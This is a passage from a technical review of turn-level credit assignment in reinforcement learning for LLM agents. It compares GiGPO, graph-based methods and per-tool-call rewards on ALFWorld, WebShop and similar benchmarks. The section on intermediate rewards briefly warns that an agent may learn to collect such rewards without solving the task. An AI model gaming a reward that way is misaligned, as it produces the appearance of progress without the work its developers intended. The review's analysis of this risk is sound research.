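| GRPO | 72.8 ± 3.6 | 77.6 ± 5.2 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 66.1 ± 3.7 |
| GiGPO, F = standard deviation | 86.7 ± 1.7 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 65.0 ± 3.2 | 72.8 ± 3.2 |
| GiGPO, F = 1 | 86.1 ± 4.7 | 90.2 ± 2.3 | 67.4 ± 4.5 | 75.2 ± 3.8 |

GiGPO with $F = 1$ beat GRPO by about 13 points in ALFWorld and by 9 to 11 in WebShop. The ALFWorld gains are large compared with the variation between seeds. GiGPO's lead over PPO in WebShop with the larger model is less certain, because it is 6.5 points and the spreads are 4 to 5 points.

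In ALFWorld, PPO trailed GRPO by 18 points with the smaller model but led by 3 with the larger one. All methods shared the same hyperparameters, which may not have suited PPO. The comparison therefore does not show how well a carefully tuned critic would perform.

The gains were also larger on some household tasks than others. With the smaller model and $F = 1$, success at finding two objects and putting both away rose from 53.5% under GRPO to 79.5%. Success at the simplest task, which involves one object, rose from 85.3% to 96.0%. This is consistent with credit for each turn mattering more in longer tasks, although the simple task also had less room for improvement.

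In an ablation with the smaller model, removing the step-level advantage, which leaves essentially GRPO, markedly lowered success in WebShop and on the harder household tasks. Removing only the trajectory-level advantage lowered success substantially on every task. The choice of $F$ made much less difference.

Feng and colleagues also got a gain of this size with DAPO, which resamples uninformative tasks and loosens the upper clipping limit but gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. With the smaller model in WebShop, DAPO reached a success rate of 66.1%, about the same as GiGPO. Adding both of DAPO's changes to GiGPO raised success to 75.0%, so the two approaches seem to address different problems.

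The discount could also explain part of the improvement, because it rewards GiGPO's agent for finishing quickly, while GRPO's agent has no such incentive. Training GiGPO with $\gamma = 1$ would remove that incentive and show how much of the gain remains from comparing actions alone.

GiGPO adds almost nothing to the cost. In an ALFWorld run with the smaller model, generating attempts, computing probabilities and updating the model took about 363 seconds per update. Grouping the states took 0.01 seconds and computing the step-level advantages took 0.53, for a total of 0.15%. (Feng and colleagues put the share below 0.002%, apparently a fraction labelled as a percentage.)

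### Where the matching states come from

Feng and colleagues recorded how often each state occurred within a group of eight ALFWorld attempts at three points in training:

| Visits to the state | Update 10 | Update 75 | Update 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2% | 33.1% | 20.7% |
| 2 to 8 | 43.2% | 48.9% | 69.6% |
| 9 or more | 22.7% | 18.1% | 9.7% |

About two thirds of the states recurred early in training, and nearly four fifths did near the end. The share of actions with a match is much higher, because a state visited 50 times contributes 50 actions. The published distribution implies that at most about 6% of actions came from states visited only once. *PGPO* (2026) reports a similar figure for its own ALFWorld training, where 3.2% of actions had no match and 59% belonged to groups of 16 or more. Recurrence is also common in WebShop. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic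 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found an average group size of about 5 in both ALFWorld and WebShop.

Many of these matches come from loops. If a state has nine visits across eight attempts, at least one attempt must have returned to it. At update 10, such states accounted for more than two thirds of all actions, even on the most conservative reading of the distribution. An untrained agent often tries something that has no effect or walks back to a place it has just left, and each return adds another action to the group. If the attempt eventually succeeds, discounting gives the action that broke the loop a higher return than the earlier actions from that state. If the attempt fails, all of its returns are zero, so comparing the repeated visits can't reveal which action would have been better.

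Loops become rarer as the agent improves. By update 140, the most common sizes for groups of recurring states were two, seven and eight, and Feng and colleagues take the cluster around eight as a sign that all eight attempts now follow a consistent policy. If all eight attempts take the same action and finish in the same number of turns, their returns are identical. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such a group, like a group with one member, provides no comparison between actions. The number of matches is therefore only an upper limit on the number of useful comparisons.

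Agents trained with GiGPO can still loop. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) describes an ALFWorld agent trained with GiGPO that searched a countertop and then a toilet without finding the object it needed. On its third turn, it returned to the countertop, although it wrote in its reasoning that it had already looked there. The example comes from a comparison meant to favour a competing method, so it does not show how often GiGPO agents loop.

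The distribution also suggests that states occurring only once don't explain the ablation's substantial drop on every task. Actions from these states receive no credit without the trajectory-level advantage, but there are too few of them to account for the drop. It may instead come from comparing actions across matched states, which can be noisy when a group is small and misleading when two states only look the same.

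### Identical observations at different points in a task

GiGPO's comparison is fair only if two matching states leave the agent with the same problem to solve. This holds in Sokoban, where a picture of the grid shows the whole puzzle. Feng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on small Sokoban puzzles. The model solved 67.1% of them when trained with GRPO, 76.9% with GiGPO and $F$ set to the standard deviation, and 81.0% with GiGPO and $F = 1$.

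In ALFWorld, the observation can leave out essential information, such as what the agent is carrying. In one of Feng and colleagues' transcripts, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. On turn 4, it arrives at countertop 1 while looking for an egg and sees a list of objects. On turn 10, it returns with the heated egg, and the environment gives exactly the same text. The right action was to search somewhere else on turn 4 and to put the egg down on turn 10.

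A hash table keyed on the observation would treat these as two visits to one state. With a reward of 1 on turn 10, putting the egg down has a return of 1. Going to countertop 2, where the agent found the egg, has a return of $0.95^6 = 0.74$. If the group contained only these two visits and $F$ were 1, the step-level advantages would be +0.13 and −0.13. GiGPO would penalise a correct decision because the agent made it earlier in the task.

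A WebShop transcript in the same paper has a similar problem. The agent selects a colour and then a size, but the text of the product page does not record either choice. The code therefore cannot use the observation to distinguish the state before the first selection, when buying would be a mistake, from the state after the second, when buying is the sensible next step.

The agent's prompt contains a short history as well as the current observation, so actions in the same step-level group may be responses to different prompts. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how much this distorts the advantages. During training, they formed stricter groups in which both the current state and the recent history matched, and used the advantages from those groups as a reference. GiGPO's advantages differed noticeably from the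 reference, and GRPO's differed even more. Matching on the current state alone is therefore imperfect, but it still appears better than comparing whole attempts.

The reference is uncertain because the stricter groups were small, so some of the difference that He and colleagues describe as bias could be noise in the reference. Small groups are also why GiGPO cannot simply require the history to match. Adding the previous two observations to the key would separate the two visits to the countertop, since the agent came from the fridge on one visit and the microwave on the other. But it would also separate many comparable visits, and He and colleagues found that few steps had a full match.

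Their solution averages the advantages from several groups, giving more weight to groups whose members share a longer history. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) raises the same concern about comparing decisions made after different amounts of progress. GAGPO and graph methods have since built fuller value estimates from the group.

### When states never recur

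When a state occurs only once, the action taken from it has no others to compare with. The average return for that state is the action's own return, so the step-level advantage is zero and the action receives only the trajectory-level advantage. If no states recur except the shared starting point, GiGPO is close to GRPO. Feng and colleagues present this as a lower bound on GiGPO's performance. That is reassuring, but it also means that GiGPO loses its benefit in open-ended tasks, where states rarely recur and credit for individual turns could be most useful.

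When a group of agents repairs the same program, they all start with the same repository, and several may open the same file, so their first few states can match. Once each agent has made its own edit, the files differ, perhaps only in a variable name, and the states may never match exactly again. If the state includes the full transcript, any difference in wording permanently separates two attempts. Even if two attempts had a 50% chance of matching at each turn, their transcripts would be identical after ten turns only about 0.1% of the time.

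Open-ended search has the same difficulty, because different queries usually return different documents. Feng and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule for their search agents and grouped states whose texts were more than 90% similar. *STAPO* (2026) also uses similarity for free text but keeps exact matching for structured observations. The quality of the comparison then depends on the rule that decides whether two states are equivalent, which *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) calls a state identifier. Text similarity is unreliable for software work, because two test logs of several hundred lines may differ only in whether the crucial test passed, and two equivalent programs may have little text in common.

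GiGPO's search agents averaged 42.1% over seven question-answering benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter model and 47.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 32.5% and 38.5% for Search-R1 trained with PPO. Much of that lead comes from one small benchmark, Bamboogle. Without it, the gap shrinks from 9 or 10 points to about 5 with either model. Search-R1's averages were about a point higher with GRPO, but neither comparison isolates the effect of GiGPO's step-level advantage. GRPO with Deng and colleagues' likelihood penalty scored slightly higher than GiGPO at both model sizes, without giving turns separate credit.

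These search tasks were also short, with at most four turns. The larger model averaged about 0.9 tool calls on single-step questions and 1.6 on questions that need several steps. Most attempts therefore contained only two or three decisions, and all attempts in a group made the first decision from the same question. The results are weak evidence of how GiGPO would perform with a research agent that makes dozens of different searches.

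Free conversation is a more direct test. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to coordinate everyday plans, such as splitting a bill or finding a time to meet. Each participant knows something the other does not. A program checks whether the final plan suits both, and an AI judge checks that the conversation supports the plan. Kang and colleagues note that identical states rarely recur in such conversations.

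The untrained model succeeded in 20.4% of 240 test tasks. Training raised this to 26.3% with GRPO, 25.0% with PPO and 24.6% with GiGPO. GiGPO solved only four fewer tasks than GRPO, too small a difference to show that step-level grouping was harmful. But one would expect this result if GiGPO had found few states to compare.

Kang and colleagues obtained 28.3% with a method that creates the missing comparisons. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, so no plan is right for both. After every turn, the training code prompts the agent for the plan it would record at that point and checks that plan against both versions. The code gives credit to a turn if the agent's plans begin to fit their own versions after it. The improvement over GRPO is only five tasks, and the method still uses PPO's critic. It also requires paired scenarios and a program that can check an unfinished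 plan, which are much easier to provide for splitting a bill than for a long software repair.

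## GAGPO and graph methods: value estimates built from the group

GiGPO compares the return after a turn with the average return from the state in which the agent took it. It uses that average only as a baseline, so a good turn in a failed attempt cannot score above it. Several methods from 2026 also use such averages to evaluate the state a turn led to. If the sampled attempts are enough to estimate how promising each state is, training can credit a turn for reaching a better state, even if the agent later failed. Bootstrapping from a critic does the same, but these methods estimate state values from the attempts in the group instead of training a second network.

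For example, suppose an agent starts in a hallway and has to pick up a mug in the kitchen. In its first attempt, it goes to the bedroom, the kitchen, the pantry and back to the kitchen, then picks up the mug. In its second, it goes straight to the kitchen but then steps into the garden and gets locked out, so the attempt fails. The agent's first move was better in the second attempt, yet GRPO penalises that move and rewards the trip to the bedroom.

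### GAGPO: averages in place of a critic

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GAGPO*, start from the same groups of matching states as GiGPO. The value of a state $s$ is the average discounted return $\hat R$ over all visits to it, $G(s)$, by any attempt in the group. That value takes the critic's place in generalized advantage estimation:

$$\bar V(s) = \frac{1}{|G(s)|}\sum_{(j,u)\in G(s)} \hat R_u^{(j)}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1}) - \bar V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat A_{t+1}$$

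The temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ is the reward for a turn plus the change in estimated value over that turn. The code works backwards from the last turn, computing each turn's advantage as its own error plus a share of the next turn's advantage. Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 and $\lambda$ to 0.8, so the share is 76%. Each step is a whole turn, so the final reward does not shrink with every token as it does in ordinary PPO.

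In the example, the kitchen has three visits with returns of 0.90, 1 and 0, so its value is 0.63. The hallway's value is 0.41. Going straight to the kitchen has an error of 0.95 × 0.63 − 0.41 = +0.20, even though the attempt failed. But the next move, into the garden, has an error of −0.63, and GAGPO adds 76% of that to the first move's error. The good first move therefore gets an advantage of −0.29. A later mistake affects a good turn less the more turns there are between them, but after five turns a quarter of the penalty still remains.

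GAGPO also drops the trajectory-level advantage that GiGPO adds to every turn. It standardises the advantages across all turns in the group and clips each action as a whole instead of token by token. The table shows percentage success rates after 160 updates, averaged over three seeds. Zhu and colleagues ran all three methods themselves with Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
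|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.3 ± 3.6 | 73.2 ± 4.6 | 66.4 ± 4.4 | 66.8 ± 1.7 |
| GiGPO | 88.1 ± 2.0 | 88.8 ± 4.5 | 62.5 ± 1.1 | 73.3 ± 1.9 |
| GAGPO | 93.5 ± 1.3 | 95.6 ± 0.9 | 78.1 ± 1.1 | 77.5 ± 3.0 |

Bootstrapping explains only part of these gains. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes bootstrapping and makes $\hat A_t$ GiGPO's step-level advantage without the division. With the smaller model in ALFWorld, that setting reached 91.7%, less than two points below the default. A separate ablation that used full returns scored 87.1%, so the benefit of bootstrapping could be from about 2 to 6 points. Setting $\lambda = 0$, which relies entirely on the averages, gave 85.8%. Going back to token-by-token clipping lowered the score by 4 points, and removing the standardisation lowered it by 9.

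The discount $\gamma$ mattered more than $\lambda$. With $\gamma = 1$, success fell to 82.7%, below GiGPO's result. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise that builds up over long horizons, but that setting also removes the incentive to finish quickly.

GAGPO depends on recurring states even more than GiGPO does. If a state is visited only once in the group, its value is the return of the attempt that visited it. When an attempt passes through two such states in a row, their values cancel and the error is zero. If the attempts in a group shared only their starting point, GAGPO would give credit only to the first turn, whereas GiGPO would fall back on something close to GRPO. This hardly matters in ALFWorld, where few turns come from states visited only once.

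### GraphGPO: the shortest route to success

*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents GraphGPO, which merges all attempts at a task into one graph. Identical states become a single node, and each action becomes an arrow from one node to the next. In the example, the failed attempt's path from the hallway to the kitchen joins the successful attempt's path from the kitchen to the mug, so the graph contains a route that neither attempt took.

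The code finds the smallest number of moves, $d(s)$, from each state to success. It then scores a move from $s$ to $s'$ as

$$R^G = r_{\text{succ}}\; \omega^{\,d(s')+1}$$

where $r_{\text{succ}}$ is the reward for success and $\omega$, between 0 and 1, discounts longer routes. The 1 is the cost of the move itself, and the method also allows other costs, such as the price of a tool call. A state with no route to success counts as one move farther away than the farthest state that has one. GraphGPO compares the scores of all moves that leave the same state, divides by their standard deviation and adds the ordinary GRPO advantage.

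The kitchen is one move from success, and the hallway, bedroom and pantry are two moves away. The garden has no route, so it counts as three. With $\omega = 0.5$, the seven moves receive the following advantages (GAGPO's are before standardisation):

| Move | GRPO | GAGPO | GraphGPO, graph part | GraphGPO, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful attempt** | | | | |
| Hallway to bedroom | +1.00 | +0.34 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
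| Bedroom to kitchen | +1.00 | −0.09 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Kitchen to pantry | +1.00 | +0.22 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| Pantry to kitchen | +1.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | +1.00 |
| Picking up the mug | +1.00 | +0.37 | +1.40 | +2.40 |
| **Failed attempt** | | | | |
| Hallway to kitchen | −1.00 | −0.29 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Kitchen to garden | −1.00 | −0.63 | −0.86 | −1.86 |

GAGPO gives both detours positive credit because the only attempt that visited the bedroom and the pantry happened to succeed, which makes those rooms look better than the kitchen. The graph part of GraphGPO's advantage ranks the moves correctly from both the hallway and the kitchen, but the total also includes the trajectory-level advantage. As a result, the good first move avoids the penalty but gets no credit, and the detour to the pantry still gets some.

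Such moves are common, at least early in training. Cheng and colleagues classified the steps in ALFWorld attempts and found that 22% of steps in failed attempts made progress, while 65% of steps in successful attempts did not.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GraphGPO solved 92.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.9% for GiGPO and 77.9% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it led GiGPO by one point, about as much as results varied between seeds. The gap was larger in Sokoban, where a vision-language model solved 87.0% of puzzles with GraphGPO and 76.9% with GiGPO. However, Feng and colleagues had reached 81.0% with the version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

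Sokoban also provides the best evidence that the graph itself helps. Without the trajectory-level advantage, GraphGPO still reached 83.1%, while GiGPO dropped to 62.5%. In ALFWorld, both methods scored about 91.5% after the same change. This fits the fact that merging states is safer in Sokoban than in ALFWorld.

GraphGPO may also need fewer attempts. In WebShop, it matched GiGPO at about 74% with four attempts per task instead of eight. Building the graph and computing the advantages took 0.13 seconds of an update lasting about five minutes, so halving the number of attempts would save far more time than the graph adds. Adding DAPO's Dynamic Sampling to GiGPO helped more than the graph did, though it required extra attempts. It raised GiGPO to 96.4% in ALFWorld and 81.3% in WebShop, above GraphGPO without Dynamic Sampling. Combining GraphGPO with Dynamic Sampling reached 98.4% and 85.7%.

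### G2PO: the gain in average value

*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) introduced a second graph method, G2PO. It builds much the same graph but values each state by its average discounted return, as GAGPO does, instead of by its distance from success. G2PO adds two terms to the GRPO advantage. The first compares the values of the states that different actions reached from the same state. The second is the gain in value from each move, standardised across all moves in the graph.

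The graph-wide comparison is included because a comparison within one state doesn't reflect how much the choice there matters. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to cool a bowl and put it in the microwave, but it has just put a cup there instead. From that poor position, it goes to the fridge, which it needs to cool the bowl. This move scores +0.55 when compared with the other moves from the same state, and +2.1 when compared with the gains from all moves in the graph.

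In the mug example, going straight to the kitchen gains about 0.22 in value, and the later mistake doesn't affect that gain. Going to the bedroom, however, gains 0.43, because G2PO's averages have the same weakness as GAGPO's. GraphGPO avoids that error by using only the best route, which is reasonable when the same action always has the same effect. In a game like Frozen Lake, one lucky slide across the ice would make a dangerous square look close to the goal, and an average over several visits would be safer. GraphGPO's proofs assume a deterministic environment, and one also treats the graph as fixed, although a different sample of attempts would produce a different graph.

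G2PO reached 95.0% in ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers also tested it on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code that calls the interfaces of simulated apps. A 14-billion-parameter model solved 27.6% of these tasks with G2PO, 25.7% with GiGPO, 24.8% with GRPO and 19.1% with PPO. The researchers report no measure of variation between runs for the small lead over GiGPO. The result suggests that G2PO can work with a larger model and more varied observations, but AppWorld groups also have the fewest visits to average, about two per state.

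### Identical observations with different work left

Like GiGPO, these methods can treat two different situations as the same state. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem in ALFWorld by adding the agent's location and held items to each observation.

That does not separate every case. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, published in October 2026, describes an ALFWorld task in which the agent visits the same countertop empty-handed twice. Between the visits, it picks up a target object and moves it elsewhere. A summary of the current state is the same both times, but less work remains on the later visit.

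Suppose 30% of attempts succeed after an early visit and 80% after a late one. If agents usually go to the fridge on early visits and open a drawer on late ones, opening the drawer appears far better, even if neither action affects the outcome. In a graph of shortest routes, the merged node also creates a false shortcut, because the early visit appears as close to success as the late one.

The paper's method, MCGPO, keeps GraphGPO's training objective and adds a limited number of more careful comparisons. It selects them as follows:

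1. A program records the agent's progress before each action on a task-specific checklist. Two decisions are comparable only if both the state summary and the progress match.
2. The code splits the eight attempts into two halves. One half supplies pairs of different actions from a matching situation, and the other half supplies the evidence about which action is better. The halves then swap roles.
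3. Each action in a pair needs at least one attempt in the evidence half that took the same action in the same situation. If an exact match lacks this support, the code tries a coarser one that ignores details such as which product page is open but keeps the checklist.
4. The action with the higher success rate in the evidence half becomes the preferred one. An additional loss term then raises the probability of that response relative to the other.

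The weight of each pair depends on the evidence. If $\hat u$ is the difference between the two success rates and $n$ is the number of attempts behind the less well-supported action, the weight is

$$|\hat u| \times \frac{n}{n+2} \times q$$

where $q$ is 1 for an exact match and 0.7 for a coarse one. A coarse match with one success for one action and one failure for the other therefore has a weight of 1 × 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.23.

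The evidence was usually this thin. Over three WebShop runs, the method accepted 1,990 pairs in 750 updates, or fewer than three per update. Coarse matches supplied 91% of the pairs, and in 78% the weaker side had only one attempt behind it. The preferences were still informative. In 1,217 cases, the two attempts that supplied a pair had different outcomes, and the attempt with the preferred action succeeded in 1,093 of them.

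The gains over GraphGPO are harder to establish. The table shows percentage success rates averaged over the last five evaluations and three seeds.

| Setting | GraphGPO | MCGPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 92.6 | 93.7 | 1.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5 7B | 94.8 | 96.3 | 1.5 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77.0 | 78.1 | 1.1 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 7B | 80.7 | 81.2 | 0.5 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 4B | 78.2 | 82.1 | 4.0 |
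| WebShop, Qwen3 8B | 79.7 | 84.8 | 5.2 |

With only three seeds per setting, the 95% confidence interval for the gain includes zero in every row. The Qwen3 results are the most convincing, because all six pairs of runs improved. If the method made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 64.

In WebShop, MCGPO also uses more information than GraphGPO, which uses only the final outcome. MCGPO's checklist draws on the program that scores purchases, including whether the product's attributes, options and price match the request. This extra information does not automatically help. When the researchers turned changes in the checklist into rewards for GraphGPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved only 69.8% of the tasks in a single run.

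Matching on progress seems to matter more than simply adding comparisons. Versions that matched only on state scored 4 to 10 points below the full method. The largest gap exceeds any of the full method's leads over GraphGPO, which suggests that badly matched comparisons can make training worse than having none.

### Other ways to find matches

Cheng and colleagues tested how well GraphGPO handles irrelevant differences in text by inserting random advertisements into WebShop's pages. With up to two advertisements, each with a 60% chance of appearing, GraphGPO fell to 74.2% with exact matching. It stayed at 78.3% when it merged pages whose embeddings (numerical summaries of their text) were more than 95% similar.

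*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) matches single steps by meaning. A pretrained text-comparison model, kept fixed during training, compares each step of a failed attempt with the steps of the longest successful one. A step earns credit if it resembles a part of the successful attempt that no step has yet matched, so an agent cannot collect credit repeatedly by looping. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method achieved success rates of 93.7% in ALFWorld and 74.8% in WebShop, compared with GiGPO's published 86.7% and 65.0%. The improvement was smaller with the 7-billion-parameter model.

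According to the overview in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, RTMC merges attempts into trees of shared states, so that different continuations from the same state contribute to one estimate, while BiPACE groups states by the policy's internal representations. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* adds progress signals to the group comparison.

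### How reliable the estimates are

A value estimated from eight attempts is noisy. If half the attempts from a state succeed, the standard error of the estimated success rate is 0.18 with eight independent attempts, 0.22 with five and 0.35 with two. Within one group, errors this large hide the effect of any turn that changes the chance of success by only a few percentage points, although they partly cancel over many updates.

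Repeated visits to a state within one attempt add little evidence because they share the same outcome. At one point in GAGPO's ALFWorld training, the average turn belonged to a group of 43 visits, which came from at most eight attempts. G2PO's proof that averaging reduces variance in proportion to the number of visits assumes that every visit comes from a different attempt, which is false when an attempt loops back to the same state.

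The evidence also comes mostly from ALFWorld and WebShop, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. ALFWorld leaves little room for further comparison now that several methods exceed 95%. In WebShop, the baselines differ so much between papers that their headline gains are not comparable. These are the success rates in per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Paper's new method | GRPO | GiGPO | New method |
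|---|---|---|---|
| GAGPO | 66.4 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| GraphGPO | 71.4 | 73.8 | 78.7 |
| G2PO | 56.8 | 67.4 | 71.2 |

G2PO's result is no better than GRPO's in the GraphGPO experiments, partly because Cheng and colleagues used a version of WebShop with more detailed page text, which helped every method they ran. The G2PO comparison uses the GRPO and GiGPO results that Feng and colleagues published. The researchers who proposed each method also chose its settings. GraphGPO's $\omega$, for example, is 0.1 in ALFWorld, 0.2 in WebShop and 0.8 in Sokoban, and 0.2 gave the best WebShop result of the five values tested.

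The MCGPO paper independently retrained GraphGPO, for 250 updates instead of 150, and came within two points of the original results in all four Qwen2.5 settings. It did not rerun GRPO or GiGPO, so this confirms GraphGPO's performance but not its advantage over them.

### In what sense these methods have no critic

GAGPO, GraphGPO and G2PO are critic-free in the practical sense that they don't store or train a second network. In reinforcement learning more broadly, a critic is any value estimate that training uses to judge actions, so GAGPO's $\bar V(s)$ is a critic. It is a lookup table that the code builds for one task, uses for one update and then discards. Bootstrapping from it carries the same risk of bias as bootstrapping from a network, as the bedroom's inflated value in the mug example shows.

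Unlike a network, the table describes the policy that produced the current attempts, so it needs no warm-up and cannot lag behind as the agent improves.

The lookup table cannot generalise to new states. A trained critic can estimate the value of a state that no attempt has visited before because it uses the same parameters for all states and tasks. After an agent makes an original edit to a program, for example, the table has no other visits to average, but a critic might still predict a good chance of success because most of the tests now pass, as they did before many earlier successes. A critic can also distinguish better from worse states in a group where all eight attempts fail. GAGPO assigns every state in such a group a value of zero, and GraphGPO has no successful state from which to measure distance.

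None of these papers shows whether a good critic would do better in ALFWorld or WebShop. Zhu and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and the G2PO paper all copied their PPO results for these benchmarks from Feng and colleagues, who had not tuned PPO separately. Cheng and colleagues also compared those results with new runs in environments with more informative observations. A fair test would train PPO in the same improved environments, with a critic that estimates the value of each turn.

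## Rewards for individual tool calls and searches

GiGPO and the graph methods derive every turn's credit from the final reward, so the agent learns little or nothing from a task that every attempt fails. Another approach is to reward some actions before the end, such as a search that returns a document containing the answer. This approach can keep the group comparison and still distinguish a good search from a bad one when both attempts fail. But someone has to define what counts as a good action, and an agent may learn to collect that reward without solving the task.

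### MT-GRPO: separate advantages for searching and answering

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment* (Zeng, Wei et al., 2025) tests rewards for individual tool calls on a task with only two turns. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reads a trivia question, may search Wikipedia once, and then answers. The search earns 0.2 if the tool call runs without an error and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appears in the result. The outcome reward is 1 for an exact match and 0.5 if the response contains an accepted answer, plus up to 0.4 for correct formatting.

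Their method, MT-GRPO, standardises the two kinds of reward separately over 21 attempts at the same question. This gives each attempt $i$ a turn-level advantage $A_i^T$ and an outcome advantage $A_i^O$, which the method combines as follows:

$$A_{i,1} = A_i^T + \lambda A_i^O, \qquad A_{i,2} = A_i^O$$

The search turn gets credit for its own result and for a share $\lambda$ of the outcome (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in GAE). The answer turn gets credit only for the outcome.

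A simpler option is to add the two rewards together and run ordinary GRPO on the sum, but this can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose a good search and a correct answer are worth 1 each, and $\lambda = 1$. Of four attempts, the first succeeds at both, the second finds the right page but answers wrongly, and the other two fail at both. The second attempt then receives these advantages:

| Method | Search turn | Answer turn |
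|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, summed rewards | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| MT-GRPO | +0.42 | −0.58 |

Only MT-GRPO encourages the search and discourages the answer. The validation results, converted here to percentages, fit this explanation:

| | Tool call succeeds | Result contains the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 28.0 | 18.7 | 4.7 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
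| GRPO, summed rewards | 100 | 74.5 | 33.5 |
| MT-GRPO | 100 | 78.5 | 50.1 |

Only GRPO with the outcome reward alone failed to call the tool, although the paper's abstract says that the baselines did. That run ended up worse than the untrained model, which shows that rewarding the search can prevent a collapse. Adding the search reward to the outcome reward was enough to prevent it. The comparison between MT-GRPO and GRPO with summed rewards is the better test of whether giving each turn separate credit helps. MT-GRPO's searches found the answer only 4 percentage points more often, but its exact-match score was nearly 17 points higher, so most of the gain came from the answer turn, where summed rewards can give credit for a mistake.

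### Attempts that have diverged by turn 3

MT-GRPO's comparison of first searches is fair because every attempt makes its first search from the same question. By turn 3 of a longer task, the attempts may be in very different positions. Suppose one customer-service agent has opened the right account and has an 80% chance of success, while another has opened the wrong account and has a 20% chance. On the third turn, the first agent makes a careless mistake that lowers its chance to 60%, and the second goes back to look for the right account, which raises its chance to 30%. If training scores each turn by subtracting the average resulting chance, 45%, from the agent's own, the mistake gets +0.15 and the recovery gets −0.15. If it instead scores each turn by how much the agent's own chance changed, the mistake gets −0.20 and the recovery gets +0.10.

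Using the average third-turn score from other attempts as a baseline does not by itself bias the update, because that average does not depend on the agent's own action. It leaves a lot of noise, though, because much of the difference between two scores comes from earlier turns. The method introduces bias if it also divides by the spread of scores at that turn, which changes how much each turn counts, or if it penalises an agent for taking an expected action on turn 4 instead of turn 3.

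One remedy is to sample several continuations from each state the agent reaches, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of turns. With eight continuations per state, a task would need 64 attempts after two turns and 32,768 after five. In a 2026 version of their paper, Zeng and colleagues kept MT-GRPO in the two-turn setting and used PPO for longer searches and for Sokoban, because PPO's critic can evaluate each turn without extra attempts. In Sokoban, PPO solved 66% of puzzles with a separate reward for each turn, 51% with summed rewards and 38% with the outcome reward alone. GRPO solved 26% with summed rewards and 8% with the outcome reward.

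GiGPO avoids the problem by comparing actions only at states that recur. The three methods below, all from the second half of 2026, get their signal from different sources and avoid the problem to different degrees.

### ToolVerse: checking each turn against a known solution

*ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks backwards from their solutions. A program samples a chain of tool calls in which later calls depend on earlier ones, then fills in the details from a simulated database. A language model then writes user requests that the chain would satisfy. The tasks cover 422 environments with about 4,400 tools, and each task has a known correct sequence of calls.

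A turn earns 1 if the agent's calls include every call that the solution requires at that point, with the right arguments, and 0 otherwise. The turn's advantage is the sum of two parts:

- The local part is the turn's reward minus the group's average for the same turn, divided by the standard deviation.
- The future part does the same with the discounted rewards of later turns, and counts for half as much. If the current turn is wrong, a gate sets those later rewards to zero before the comparison.

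This method compares turns at the same position across attempts. That is easier to justify here than in open-ended search because each turn covers one stage of the task, possibly with several calls. Turn 3, for example, requires the same calls in every attempt. But a mistake on turn 2 may still have left one agent with a different database by turn 3.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two benchmarks of multi-turn tool use, in per cent:

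| Training | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 27.9 |
| GRPO | 35.3 | 30.1 |
| Local part only | 33.8 | 27.3 |
| Local and future parts, no gate | 35.0 | 28.2 |
| Full method | 37.5 | 32.4 |

The full method beat GRPO by about two points on each benchmark, but with a 4-billion-parameter model it scored slightly below GRPO on BFCL-v3. The ablation is more informative than these small gains. Rewarding only the correctness of the current turn did worse than giving every turn the same credit, so dense feedback is not necessarily better than sparse feedback if it leaves out what happens later.

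Zhou and colleagues prove that an action that differs from the known solution always receives a negative advantage if another attempt in the group matched the solution at that turn. They present this as protection against lucky mistakes. But it also penalises valid alternative routes, so the method suits tasks with essentially one correct set of calls.

### ECA: how much a search helps to predict the answer

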